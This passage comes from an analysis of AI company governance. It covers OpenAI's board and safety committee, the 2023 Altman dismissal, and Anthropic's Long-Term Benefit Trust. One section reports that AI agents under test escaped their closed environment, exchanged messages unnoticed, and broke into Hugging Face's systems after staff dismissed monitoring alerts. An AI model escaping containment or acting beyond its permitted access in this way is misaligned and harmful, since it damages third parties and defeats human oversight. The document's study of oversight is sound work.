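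Researchers could count small accidents instead, since these are common, but small accidents are a poor guide to large ones. When the Deepwater Horizon exploded and killed eleven workers, the rig had gone seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work, according to NACD, the American association of company directors. Preventing falls and cut hands takes different precautions from preventing a blowout. Near misses of the kind that could lead to a disaster, such as a relief valve that sticks in a test, are probably better evidence, but companies rarely publish them.

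Researchers have no cases to study when a type of catastrophe has never happened. Suppose five companies use a new technology for ten years without a catastrophe. Those 50 company-years are still compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 6% at each company. At 6%, at least one of the five would probably have a catastrophe within the next three years. Researchers also couldn't tell from those ten years whether the companies' boards had helped.

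### Can we extrapolate from smaller harms?

We can only extrapolate about unprecedented disasters, but there are decent reasons to think some findings carry over. At Boeing, Silicon Valley Bank and General Motors, important information about a danger reached the directors late or not at all. The companies' products were completely different, but each company had several layers of managers with reasons to soften bad news. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (2021) likewise warns boards that an organisation's hierarchy can block important safety information. A company working with a new and more dangerous technology will probably have a hierarchy too.

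Engineers also estimate the risk of accidents they have never seen by studying each step that would lead to one. Suppose a sensor fails on 1 flight in 10,000 and pilots fail to recover in 1 of every 1,000 such failures. We would then expect one crash in 10 million flights. A similar estimate for a board would multiply the chances that someone notices a danger, that the directors hear about it and that they act in time. Suppose someone notices half of all dangers, the directors hear about 24% of those, and they act in time on half of the ones they hear about. The board would then prevent about 6% of accidents. If 34% of the warnings reached the directors instead, it would prevent about 9%.

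An error in one step can make such estimates badly wrong. Boeing found in internal analyses that the software could cause a catastrophe if pilots took more than ten seconds to respond, but it assumed they would respond within four and concluded that a dangerous failure was almost inconceivable. In the example above, if pilots failed to recover in 1 case in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000, there would be a crash every 100,000 flights. With a new technology, the weakest step may be the first, recognising the danger. Giving directors direct access to the engineers would not help much with this, because even the engineers may not recognise a danger they have never seen.

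Directors also get much less feedback on catastrophic risk than on fund fees or workplace injuries. If they wrongly dismiss a warning and no accident follows, they may become more confident in the managers who reassured them. Boeing's board failed to use the feedback from the first crash in time, and some catastrophes would leave a board no chance to correct its mistake.

The stakes may also differ. A board that readily approves small safety expenses could still refuse to abandon the company's main product, particularly if the directors own shares.

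Directors' loyalty to shareholders is the strongest reason for caution. The improvements that Guo and Wang found were concentrated where the largest shareholders valued workers' safety. The research is therefore mostly evidence of what directors do about harm that shareholders either dislike or expect to pay for. Shareholders may do neither when the damage would be many times what the company is worth, and a board that serves them better could then leave everyone else in more danger.

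We can therefore reasonably apply the lessons from these cases about how warnings get lost to AI companies, but not the size of the effects. Even if independent boards do reduce workplace injuries by 9%, we have no reason to expect them to reduce catastrophic risk by the same amount, and we can't be sure they would reduce it at all.

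## OpenAI's nonprofit board and its safety committee

In November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him five days later after most of the staff threatened to leave. Under an October 2025 agreement, a committee of that board can stop the release of any OpenAI model, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding. By May 2026 the committee had formally asked for two delays. OpenAI has not said whether the committee knew of the warning signs before the company's AI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

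### What the directors knew and had at stake in 2023

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and added a commercial subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board kept control of the subsidiary and had a duty to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 without getting a seat on the board.

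The board had six members that November. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. OpenAI said at the time that its independent directors held no equity, though Quora sold a chatbot service that used OpenAI's models. Altman said he held no equity either. Brockman and Sutskever had stakes as employees.

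On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to remove Altman. They announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*), but gave no examples.

Toner gave examples on a podcast in May 2024. She said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

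More details emerged in spring 2026 at the trial of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who ran a rival AI company. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that she had liked the nonprofit structure because it could resist pressure from investors, but that it depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. Harrison Dupré reports that Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that the deployment of GPT-4 in India also concerned the directors.

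Altman rejects the charge. DW reports that when Musk's lawyer asked him whether he had misled people in business, he replied, "I do not think so." KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI, but Musk's case was about whether the company had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict does not settle what Altman told his directors.

If the former directors are right, they had a worse information problem than the chemicals company's board, because they thought they could not rely on their main source of information at all. Nobody at the chemicals company had lied.

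### How staff and investors reversed the decision

The directors had the votes to dismiss Altman but no successor whom the staff would accept. They made Murati interim chief executive and replaced her within three days with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless Altman returned and the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, although he later testified that he had worried about Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

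Many employees stood to lose a great deal of money. Investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Money was probably not their only reason for supporting Altman. They may have admired him, or assumed that the directors would not explain the dismissal because they had no good reason for it. McCauley said the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

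Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave credible. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Nadella denied at the trial that he had demanded Altman's return and described Microsoft's role as an effort to stabilise OpenAI, but he confirmed that Microsoft had made contingency plans to hire Altman and other staff. Even without a demand from Microsoft, these jobs put pressure on the board, because employees who could all move to a rich company together risked little by threatening to leave OpenAI with almost no staff.

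Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board in the settlement that brought Altman back. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chair. Nine of the ten directors who served alongside Altman in late 2026 joined after these events, so almost the whole board counts as co-opted by the measure Coles and colleagues used. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that she had worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety.

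Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo had no OpenAI shares to lose, which made it easier for them to act. But they needed the cooperation of people who did, and they had not prepared those people for the decision. A board that wants to remove a successful chief executive over safety will probably need a successor, evidence it can show to staff, and some assurance that the largest investor will not hire everyone who objects.

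### Whether safety was the reason

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for the new board. According to OpenAI's summary, published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between the old board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It found that the board had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, and without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond.

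Taylor and Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, oversaw the review. Both had joined the board in the deal that restored Altman, so they had a reason to want a conclusion that left him in place. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. Still, the former directors' accounts mostly agree with it, and none of those directors has said that the board removed Altman to stop a particular dangerous model.

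The distinction matters less than it seems, because trust is part of safety oversight. Suppose the directors of the chemicals company discover that the chief executive has misled them about which plants passed inspection. They might dismiss him without knowing of any unsafe plant, and they could truthfully say that no safety problem caused the decision. David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert whom Musk's side paid to testify, took a similar view of OpenAI. He said that if Altman had released a model without a required safety review and falsely told others that none was needed, the board could not accept it even if the model turned out to be safe.

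### What the October 2025 agreement gives the nonprofit

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have gone to court to stop it. They agreed not to object in return for about twenty commitments, which OpenAI set out in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025). The main ones on safety are:

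- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest".
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when a model passes the company's own risk thresholds.
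- The committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board, but may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives the information their members get.

OpenAI's safety committee can block the release of a new model if it doubts the company's tests, even if those tests put the model below every threshold. Managers can't validly object that a rival will take the customers. This is a much stronger power than the NYSE's rules require an audit committee to have.

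Shareholders can remove a director of the company with a two-thirds vote, though those other than the foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the change. This power is limited for now. If votes follow share ownership and the foundation holds about 22%, removing a director without the foundation's support would require holders of roughly 86% of the remaining shares to agree, and the foundation would then choose the replacement.

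The committee is less protected from its own board. Its authority comes from a resolution that the nonprofit's directors passed in September 2024, and the memorandum requires only that the nonprofit tell the attorney general before materially changing that authority. OpenAI has published neither the resolution nor the contract that gives the committee its right of approval, so outsiders can't tell which decisions count as "safety and security", or whether the committee must approve a risky internal test as well as a release.

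The attorneys general are the main outside check. They can intervene if the committee allows the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, though they would first have to find out.

### Directors' own money and the foundation's

Serving on a nonprofit's board does not by itself make a director financially disinterested. The agreement requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but it lets the company's board decide who qualifies.

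As of September 2026, six of the nonprofit's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. D'Angelo still runs Quora. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July, lead Nubank and BNY, two banks that are OpenAI customers. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. Altman has invested in several of OpenAI's partners and suppliers. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaigners' website, puts his stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. It adds that he and D'Angelo own shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which won a $20 billion contract from OpenAI about two months after the agreement.

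The committee appears less exposed to commercial conflicts of interest than the full board. When it took its present form in September 2024, its members were the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who chairs it; D'Angelo; the retired general Paul Nakasone; and the lawyer Nicole Seligman, as Peters reported in The Verge. Of the four, only D'Angelo is on the coalition's list of directors with commercial ties.

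It is unclear whether any current director owns OpenAI shares or receives them as pay. Gioino (2026) writes in Fortune that the board now includes investors who directly receive a share of the company's profits, but other accounts describe directors' stakes in suppliers and customers instead. OpenAI plans to list its shares by 2027, and securities law would then require it to disclose how many shares its directors own and how it pays them.

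The foundation owned 26% of the company at the restructuring, a stake worth about $130 billion. OpenAI then raised $122 billion in March 2026, which valued the company at $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares, the foundation's stake fell to about 22%, worth $190 billion.

Directors can't personally profit from the foundation's stake in the company, but it could still affect their judgment. If a delay cut the company's value by 1%, the stake would lose $1.9 billion, nearly twice the minimum the foundation planned in March to spend over the following year on causes such as curing diseases. The agreement forbids directors to weigh shareholders' interests, including the foundation's, in a safety decision. It tells them to consider only whether AGI benefits humanity, but a director could sincerely believe that more money for medical research serves that goal.

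The foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares. Suppose they would be worth $50 billion, and a cautious strategy has a 20% chance of reaching the target and a fast one 30%. The fast strategy would make the warrant worth $5 billion more on average, and the foundation would lose nothing on the warrant if the strategy failed. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the committee towards speed.

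### Two formal delays

Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee deals with the whole range of safety and security issues raised by widely used AI, including threats to humanity's survival and badly designed chatbots that harm people's mental health (Fortune, 2025).

The best evidence of what the safety committee has done comes from Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial on 12 May 2026, which Not For Private Gain quotes from the transcript. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay," he said. He testified that on many other occasions the committee had also delayed a model by asking for more information or data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

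The two delays are stronger evidence of active oversight than most boards can offer. The Israeli boards that Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied hardly ever disagreed with the chief executive. The delays also show that the committee's power exists in practice, at least when the committee uses it sparingly.

The lack of resistance is harder to interpret. Managers may accept the committee's decisions because they respect it, or the committee may have asked only for delays that mattered little to them. OpenAI has not said which models it delayed, for how long or why, and the length of either delay is not in the testimony. These details matter because a week's wait for one more test would be very different evidence from a refusal to release the company's main product.

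### What the committee knew before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the closed environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for about two months. The table is based on the accounts of Not For Private Gain and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

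| Date in 2026 | What happened | Did the committee know? |
|---|---|---|
| May | Staff notice supposedly isolated agents exchanging messages, but miss the significance | Undisclosed |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the test need not stop | Undisclosed |
| 4–7 July | The agents crash a server, and OpenAI repairs it and resumes testing | Undisclosed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in before OpenAI has realised that its agents were responsible | Probably not |
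| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | Yes, by 24 July at the latest |

The committee could hardly have known about the attack while it was happening, because the company's own managers did not. The decision on 27 June is a more useful test of oversight. On-call staff several levels below the board made it, and they may have had good reason at the time to think the problem was small. The main question about the committee is whether any rule required someone to tell it when agents got out of a closed environment, and OpenAI has not said whether one did.

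One employee told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while". If that is true and someone had reported the pattern, the committee could have asked about it before July.

The break-in also shows a limit of the committee's best-known power, which is to halt a release. That power can protect the public from a new model, but these agents did their damage during internal tests. The committee's remit also covers how OpenAI develops models, so it could presumably have demanded stricter containment. To do that, it would have needed reports during development, not only when a finished model came up for review.

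On 24 July OpenAI said it was carrying out a thorough review with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to Fortune (2026). It published its findings on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, also investigated, but OpenAI set the terms and gave them data from only one week, according to a New York Times report cited in a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026). It isn't known whether the committee approved those limits, objected to them or had any say.

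In his letter to Altman on 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked when the committee had first heard about the breaches and whether OpenAI had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. He asked for answers by 24 September, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier given only a partial answer to 23 questions from members of Congress.

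On 3 September, less than two months after the break-in, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a decision that clearly fell within the committee's power. OpenAI said Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models, and before the release it had paused some of the model's training and testing while it improved security. The committee may have insisted on the pause, and it may have examined the release closely and found the safeguards good enough. It could also have done little. The committee's record on Astra would be better evidence of its judgment than the two earlier delays are, but that record is not public.

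### Part-time directors on two boards

The nonprofit's board now has eleven members, and nine of them also sit on the company's board. The nonprofit can remove the company's directors, but most of those directors are its own board members. If the company's board made a reckless decision, only two of the eleven could judge it without judging their own conduct. The agreement requires annual training for directors who serve on both boards. This training may remind them of their duties, but it can't make them impartial about their own decisions.

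The committee's members also have other jobs. Sikora gives a figure of 300 hours a year for public company directors. At that rate, five members would have 1,500 hours between them, less than one full-time employee works, and other board work would take up part of that time. They are meant to oversee a company whose agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files before the break-in without anyone understanding what the agents were doing.

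Having their own staff could make up for some of this. The agreement obliges the company to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs. In September 2026, however, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone at the nonprofit worked full-time on overseeing the company. The nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only that March, mainly to give away money, and had no chief executive. Taylor testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe oversight. Taken literally, though, his answer would mean the committee relies on the people it is supposed to check.

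Employees could also warn the committee directly. In October, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers who had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation, and three of them published a letter responding to allegations about their firing (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI replied with an internal memo and a public statement. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, other employees may now hesitate to take a concern to a director. Later that month, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on models until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Their request implies that they did not consider the committee independent oversight.

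### Paul Christiano and the outside assessors

On 9 September Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee, but not the company's board. He is well known for his research on keeping AI systems under human control and used to work at OpenAI. His appointment met the agreement's requirement for a second director who serves only the nonprofit, about six weeks before the deadline.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% over the next three years. He described these figures as rough statements of belief. He also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

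His appointment probably adds more to the committee's knowledge than to its power. Like the retired engineer on the chemicals company's board, he will know which questions to ask, and he has publicly committed to taking the danger seriously, so approving an unsafe model would embarrass him. But he has only one vote in five if the other four members have stayed, and he still needs someone to tell him what happens inside the company between meetings.

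OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that in November it began letting four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work inside the company to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. These outside assessors could give the committee information that does not pass through management. This would be the most useful change so far if they can take their findings straight to Kolter, but it is unclear whether they can.

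Christiano wrote that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The agreement requires the company to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. That report would be an obvious place for OpenAI to disclose when the committee learned of the agents' behaviour, what the committee has delayed and who works for it. OpenAI had not published one by September 2026 and does not seem to have done so since.

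## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the boards of other AI companies

Trustees who own no shares in Anthropic elect four of its seven directors, so neither the founders nor outside investors choose a majority of the board. The trustees can replace those four directors, but it is unclear who makes the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. No public evidence clearly shows that the trustees or the directors have changed a safety decision, including the one that led to the six-week training delay Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026.

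### How a share with no economic value elects a majority

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the AI model Claude. Like OpenAI's commercial arm, it is a public benefit corporation. Shareholders normally elect such a company's directors, which gives the directors a reason to put shareholders ahead of the public. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by John Morley and other lawyers who helped design the trust, describes how they addressed this problem with a special class of shares. The shares let trustees with no financial stake elect a gradually increasing number of directors.

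The trust has had the right to elect four of the seven since February 2026, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, who draws on the final prospectus. Anthropic listed its shares in November. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, and *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, set out five classes:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
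|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

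The general vote decides most shareholder matters and elects the other three directors, so the founders can fill those seats alone if they agree. If most of them can't agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's Class A shares, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained at the company for 90 days.

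Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. A safety decision that cut the share price by 1% would cost each of them about $200 million, or $40 million counting only the fifth of their shares that they have not pledged to give away. Two of the founders, chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei, who are siblings, are directors.

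### Who the trustees are and what they could gain

The trust has five seats, four of which are filled. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026. The Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

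Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They must first notify the board's nominating and governance committee, and Anthropic has said that they also consult the company. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the founders helped choose the first trustees.

Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic executive, sits on the company's nominating committee. The usual rule against executives serving on that committee does not apply to Anthropic because of the trust's power over the board, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust is meant to make the board more independent, but it also exempts the company from one of the usual independence rules.

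According to Anthropic, the trustees hold no equity, do not share in profits and are paid only for their work. Now that the company is listed, an index fund in a trustee's pension may hold some Anthropic shares, but the trustee's exposure would be small. If Anthropic made up 2% of a $1 million holding in the fund, a 10% fall in its share price would cost the trustee $2,000.

A job at the company could be worth far more than that. In August, the trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he was lenient as a trustee, and his knowledge of the company may have made him a good choice. But any trustee who would like a similar job now has a reason to stay on good terms with the executives. Anthropic could reduce this conflict of interest by making trustees wait several years before joining the company.

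One-year terms could discourage dissent on an ordinary board, but a trustee who wants another term needs support from other trustees rather than from managers.

The trustees may have more trouble judging technical evidence. According to the filing, the trust has expertise in AI safety and other fields, but none of the four current trustees is known mainly for AI safety work. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists Paul Christiano, who is now on OpenAI's foundation board, as one of the original trustees. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Stubbs, who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, should at least be able to tell whether a test supports the conclusion managers draw from it.

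### What the trust's directors can do

Unlike most of OpenAI's foundation directors, Anthropic's trustees do not sit on the company's board. They elected Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that their fourth seat, which Jay Kreps resigned in May, was still empty in early October. The other directors then were the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom holders of preferred shares had elected.

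The trust can lose its majority on the board if one of its seats is empty. Suppose the three other directors want to release a model, and each director the trust elected has an 80% chance of opposing the release, independently of the others. With all four seats filled, the board would block the release only if all four opposed it, which would happen 41% of the time (0.8⁴). With one seat empty, they could at most tie the vote 3–3. Under the company's charter before the listing, the chief executive could generally break a tie, so the release would go ahead.

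This example is pessimistic because one of the other directors might also have doubts. If that director also had an 80% chance of opposing the release, a full board would block it 74% of the time. But the example shows that electing four of seven directors gives the trust a working majority only if all four seats are filled and those directors agree. Zinner also notes that one of the four seats requires an additional approval. If managers or founders could withhold that approval, they could keep the board evenly split.

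The ban on owning shares applies to the trustees, but the directors they elect may still have a financial interest in the company. Listed companies usually pay directors partly in shares. If Anthropic does the same, the directors the trust elected could lose money by withholding a profitable model. The trustees could replace a director if they thought owning shares had affected her judgment, but this would be hard to tell. Paying these directors entirely in cash would remove the problem.

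The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan runs Novartis, which has to satisfy regulators that its drugs are safe, so he knows how a company gathers evidence about rare harms and what happens when it finds some. But Novartis is a very large company to run, and neither member is an AI researcher. The bank studies suggest that the information a committee gets and the power it has matter more than whether it exists.

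### One dangerous model, from the laboratory to the trustees

Suppose Anthropic's staff find that a new model sometimes helps a tester plan a biological attack. Their new filter catches most of these requests but not all. A rival has just released a model with similar abilities, and Anthropic's managers want to release their own in two weeks.

| Who | How they might learn of the danger | What they can do | What remains unclear |
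|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and managers | From their own tests | Fix the model, delay it or propose a release | Which findings they must report to directors |
| Safety and risk committee | From managers or a risk report | Question managers and alert the full board | Whether it can stop a release by itself |
| Full board | From managers or the committee | Order a delay or dismiss the chief executive | Whether every dangerous model must come before it |
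| Trustees | From regular briefings or a risk report | Ask for an outside review, or replace directors they elected | Whether they would hear in time |

The full board could stop this release, since it has authority over the company's managers, but it is less clear whether anyone has to ask the board first. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit requirement in the prospectus to defer to the board on such decisions. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, has explicit power to halt a release.

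The two companies' directors also have different duties. OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when they make decisions about safety, while Anthropic's must balance those interests against the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. An Anthropic director could reasonably think that balancing these interests means accepting a small risk of a very large harm, and it would be hard to prove her wrong.

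Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing dangerous AI, gives the trustees a more direct role. The company publishes risk reports that explain why it continues to develop and release models. Under rules in effect since April 2026, the trustees can request an outside review of these reports and must approve the company's choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic. The company must also brief them regularly.

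Whether the trustees have a veto may depend on how managers justify a release. The trustees appear to have one if the decision to go ahead relies partly on the argument that the release adds little to the risk rivals have already created. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that both the board and the trust must approve the risk report in that case. Say the rival's model has created a 1% yearly chance of a disaster and Anthropic's would raise it to 1.1%. Managers who defended the release because it added only a tenth of a percentage point would need the trustees' approval. This requirement would not apply if they argued instead that the filter made their own model safe enough.

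Timing also limits what the trustees can do. If they had a briefing every three months, the chance of one falling within the two weeks before the release would be only about 15%. Even if they heard in time and disagreed with the board, they would have to replace at least some directors and wait for the new board to vote. Replacing directors is therefore a better way to influence the next decision than to stop this one. The trustees' powers would be much more useful if managers had to tell them about any model with dangerous abilities, say thirty days before its release.

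Before the listing, the charter required notice of some decisions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The writer loops thinks this notice was meant to let the trust prevent such decisions through its directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. The trust's power to replace a majority of the board could let it do so eventually, but more slowly than a veto would.

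### Who can overrule the trust

Trustees choose their own successors, so someone has to be able to correct them if they become careless or unreasonable. Anthropic therefore said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presented this as a safeguard for an experimental arrangement.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, which might defeat its purpose, and that Anthropic had not published the details. If a handful of large investors had enough votes, the trust would be weakest when a safety decision threatened to cost them a lot of money.

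The 2026 documents resolve part of this objection. The trust's share does not expire. In the charter that applied before the listing, loops found no way for other shareholders to override the trust, and converting its share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several share classes. Any power to override the trustees therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October. Amazon and Google, which together own about 28% of the company, hold shares that do not vote on general matters.

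The power to overrule the trust seems to have moved to people inside the company. Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders and employees can do so together, and this may be one of the limited matters on which employees' Class E shares vote. If he is right, outside investors can't remove the trust's protections by themselves, which is better than critics had feared.

But the trust is most likely to have to restrain the company's managers, who include the founders. Suppose the trust's four directors dismissed Dario Amodei for misleading them about a dangerous model. At an ordinary company controlled by its founders, they could elect a new board and bring him back. At Anthropic they would also need the employees' support. The employees might well side with the trust, since many join Anthropic because they worry about AI. But they may also own valuable shares and admire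 Amodei, and most of OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive in 2023.

If the founders' share disappears, the trust will keep its special share. The board will then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so replacing all the directors would take longer. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point. The trustees' competence would then matter even more, because fewer people could check them.

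### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and its security against theft. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

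This decision is weak evidence that the trust works, although it is the kind that the trust's supporters would hope for, since it slowed the company in a race with its rivals. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the paragraph announcing the delay, in which Amodei writes that "we recently decided" to require a higher standard and doesn't mention the board or the trust. The directors may have insisted on the delay, or they may just have heard about it from him. The trustees may also have influenced it indirectly by choosing directors who care about safety.

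The founders' own views could explain the delay just as well. Mowshowitz had read the October filing as saying that Anthropic would let in outside evaluators but would not otherwise slow down by itself, because the whole industry had to slow down. The delay shows that management was willing to do somewhat more than that, but not what would have happened if management had wanted to continue and the trustees had objected, which is the situation the trust was designed for.

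The delay was also small compared with what some critics want. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group welcomed the essay but would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. A director who shared that view would probably have asked for much more than six weeks.

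Better evidence would include the date when directors first discussed the delay, what managers had proposed and whether the trustees asked for any changes. The trustees could publish some of this in their commentary, a two-page version of which ends Anthropic's first annual Public Benefit Report (Anthropic, 2026). If they used it to list the decisions they had questioned and what happened next, outsiders could begin to judge whether the trustees make a difference.

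### Founder control at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Anthropic's founders have less power over their board than the founders of several rivals have over theirs. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta, as does Elon Musk at SpaceX, which took over his AI company, xAI, in 2026. Those majorities are enough to elect every director, whereas Anthropic's founders control only three seats.

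Most directors of Alphabet and Meta are independent under stock exchange rules, but they owe their seats to the founders. Both companies pay outside directors largely in shares. In 2025, neither company had a board committee devoted to AI safety, and both assigned risk oversight mainly to committees that also handled financial audits.

A founder with this much control could protect the public better than a divided board if he took a danger seriously and was willing to lose money over it. But he could also order a release that every other director opposed. A director at any of these companies who wanted to stop the founder would have no group like Anthropic's trustees to support her.

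### Outside auditors as a source of information

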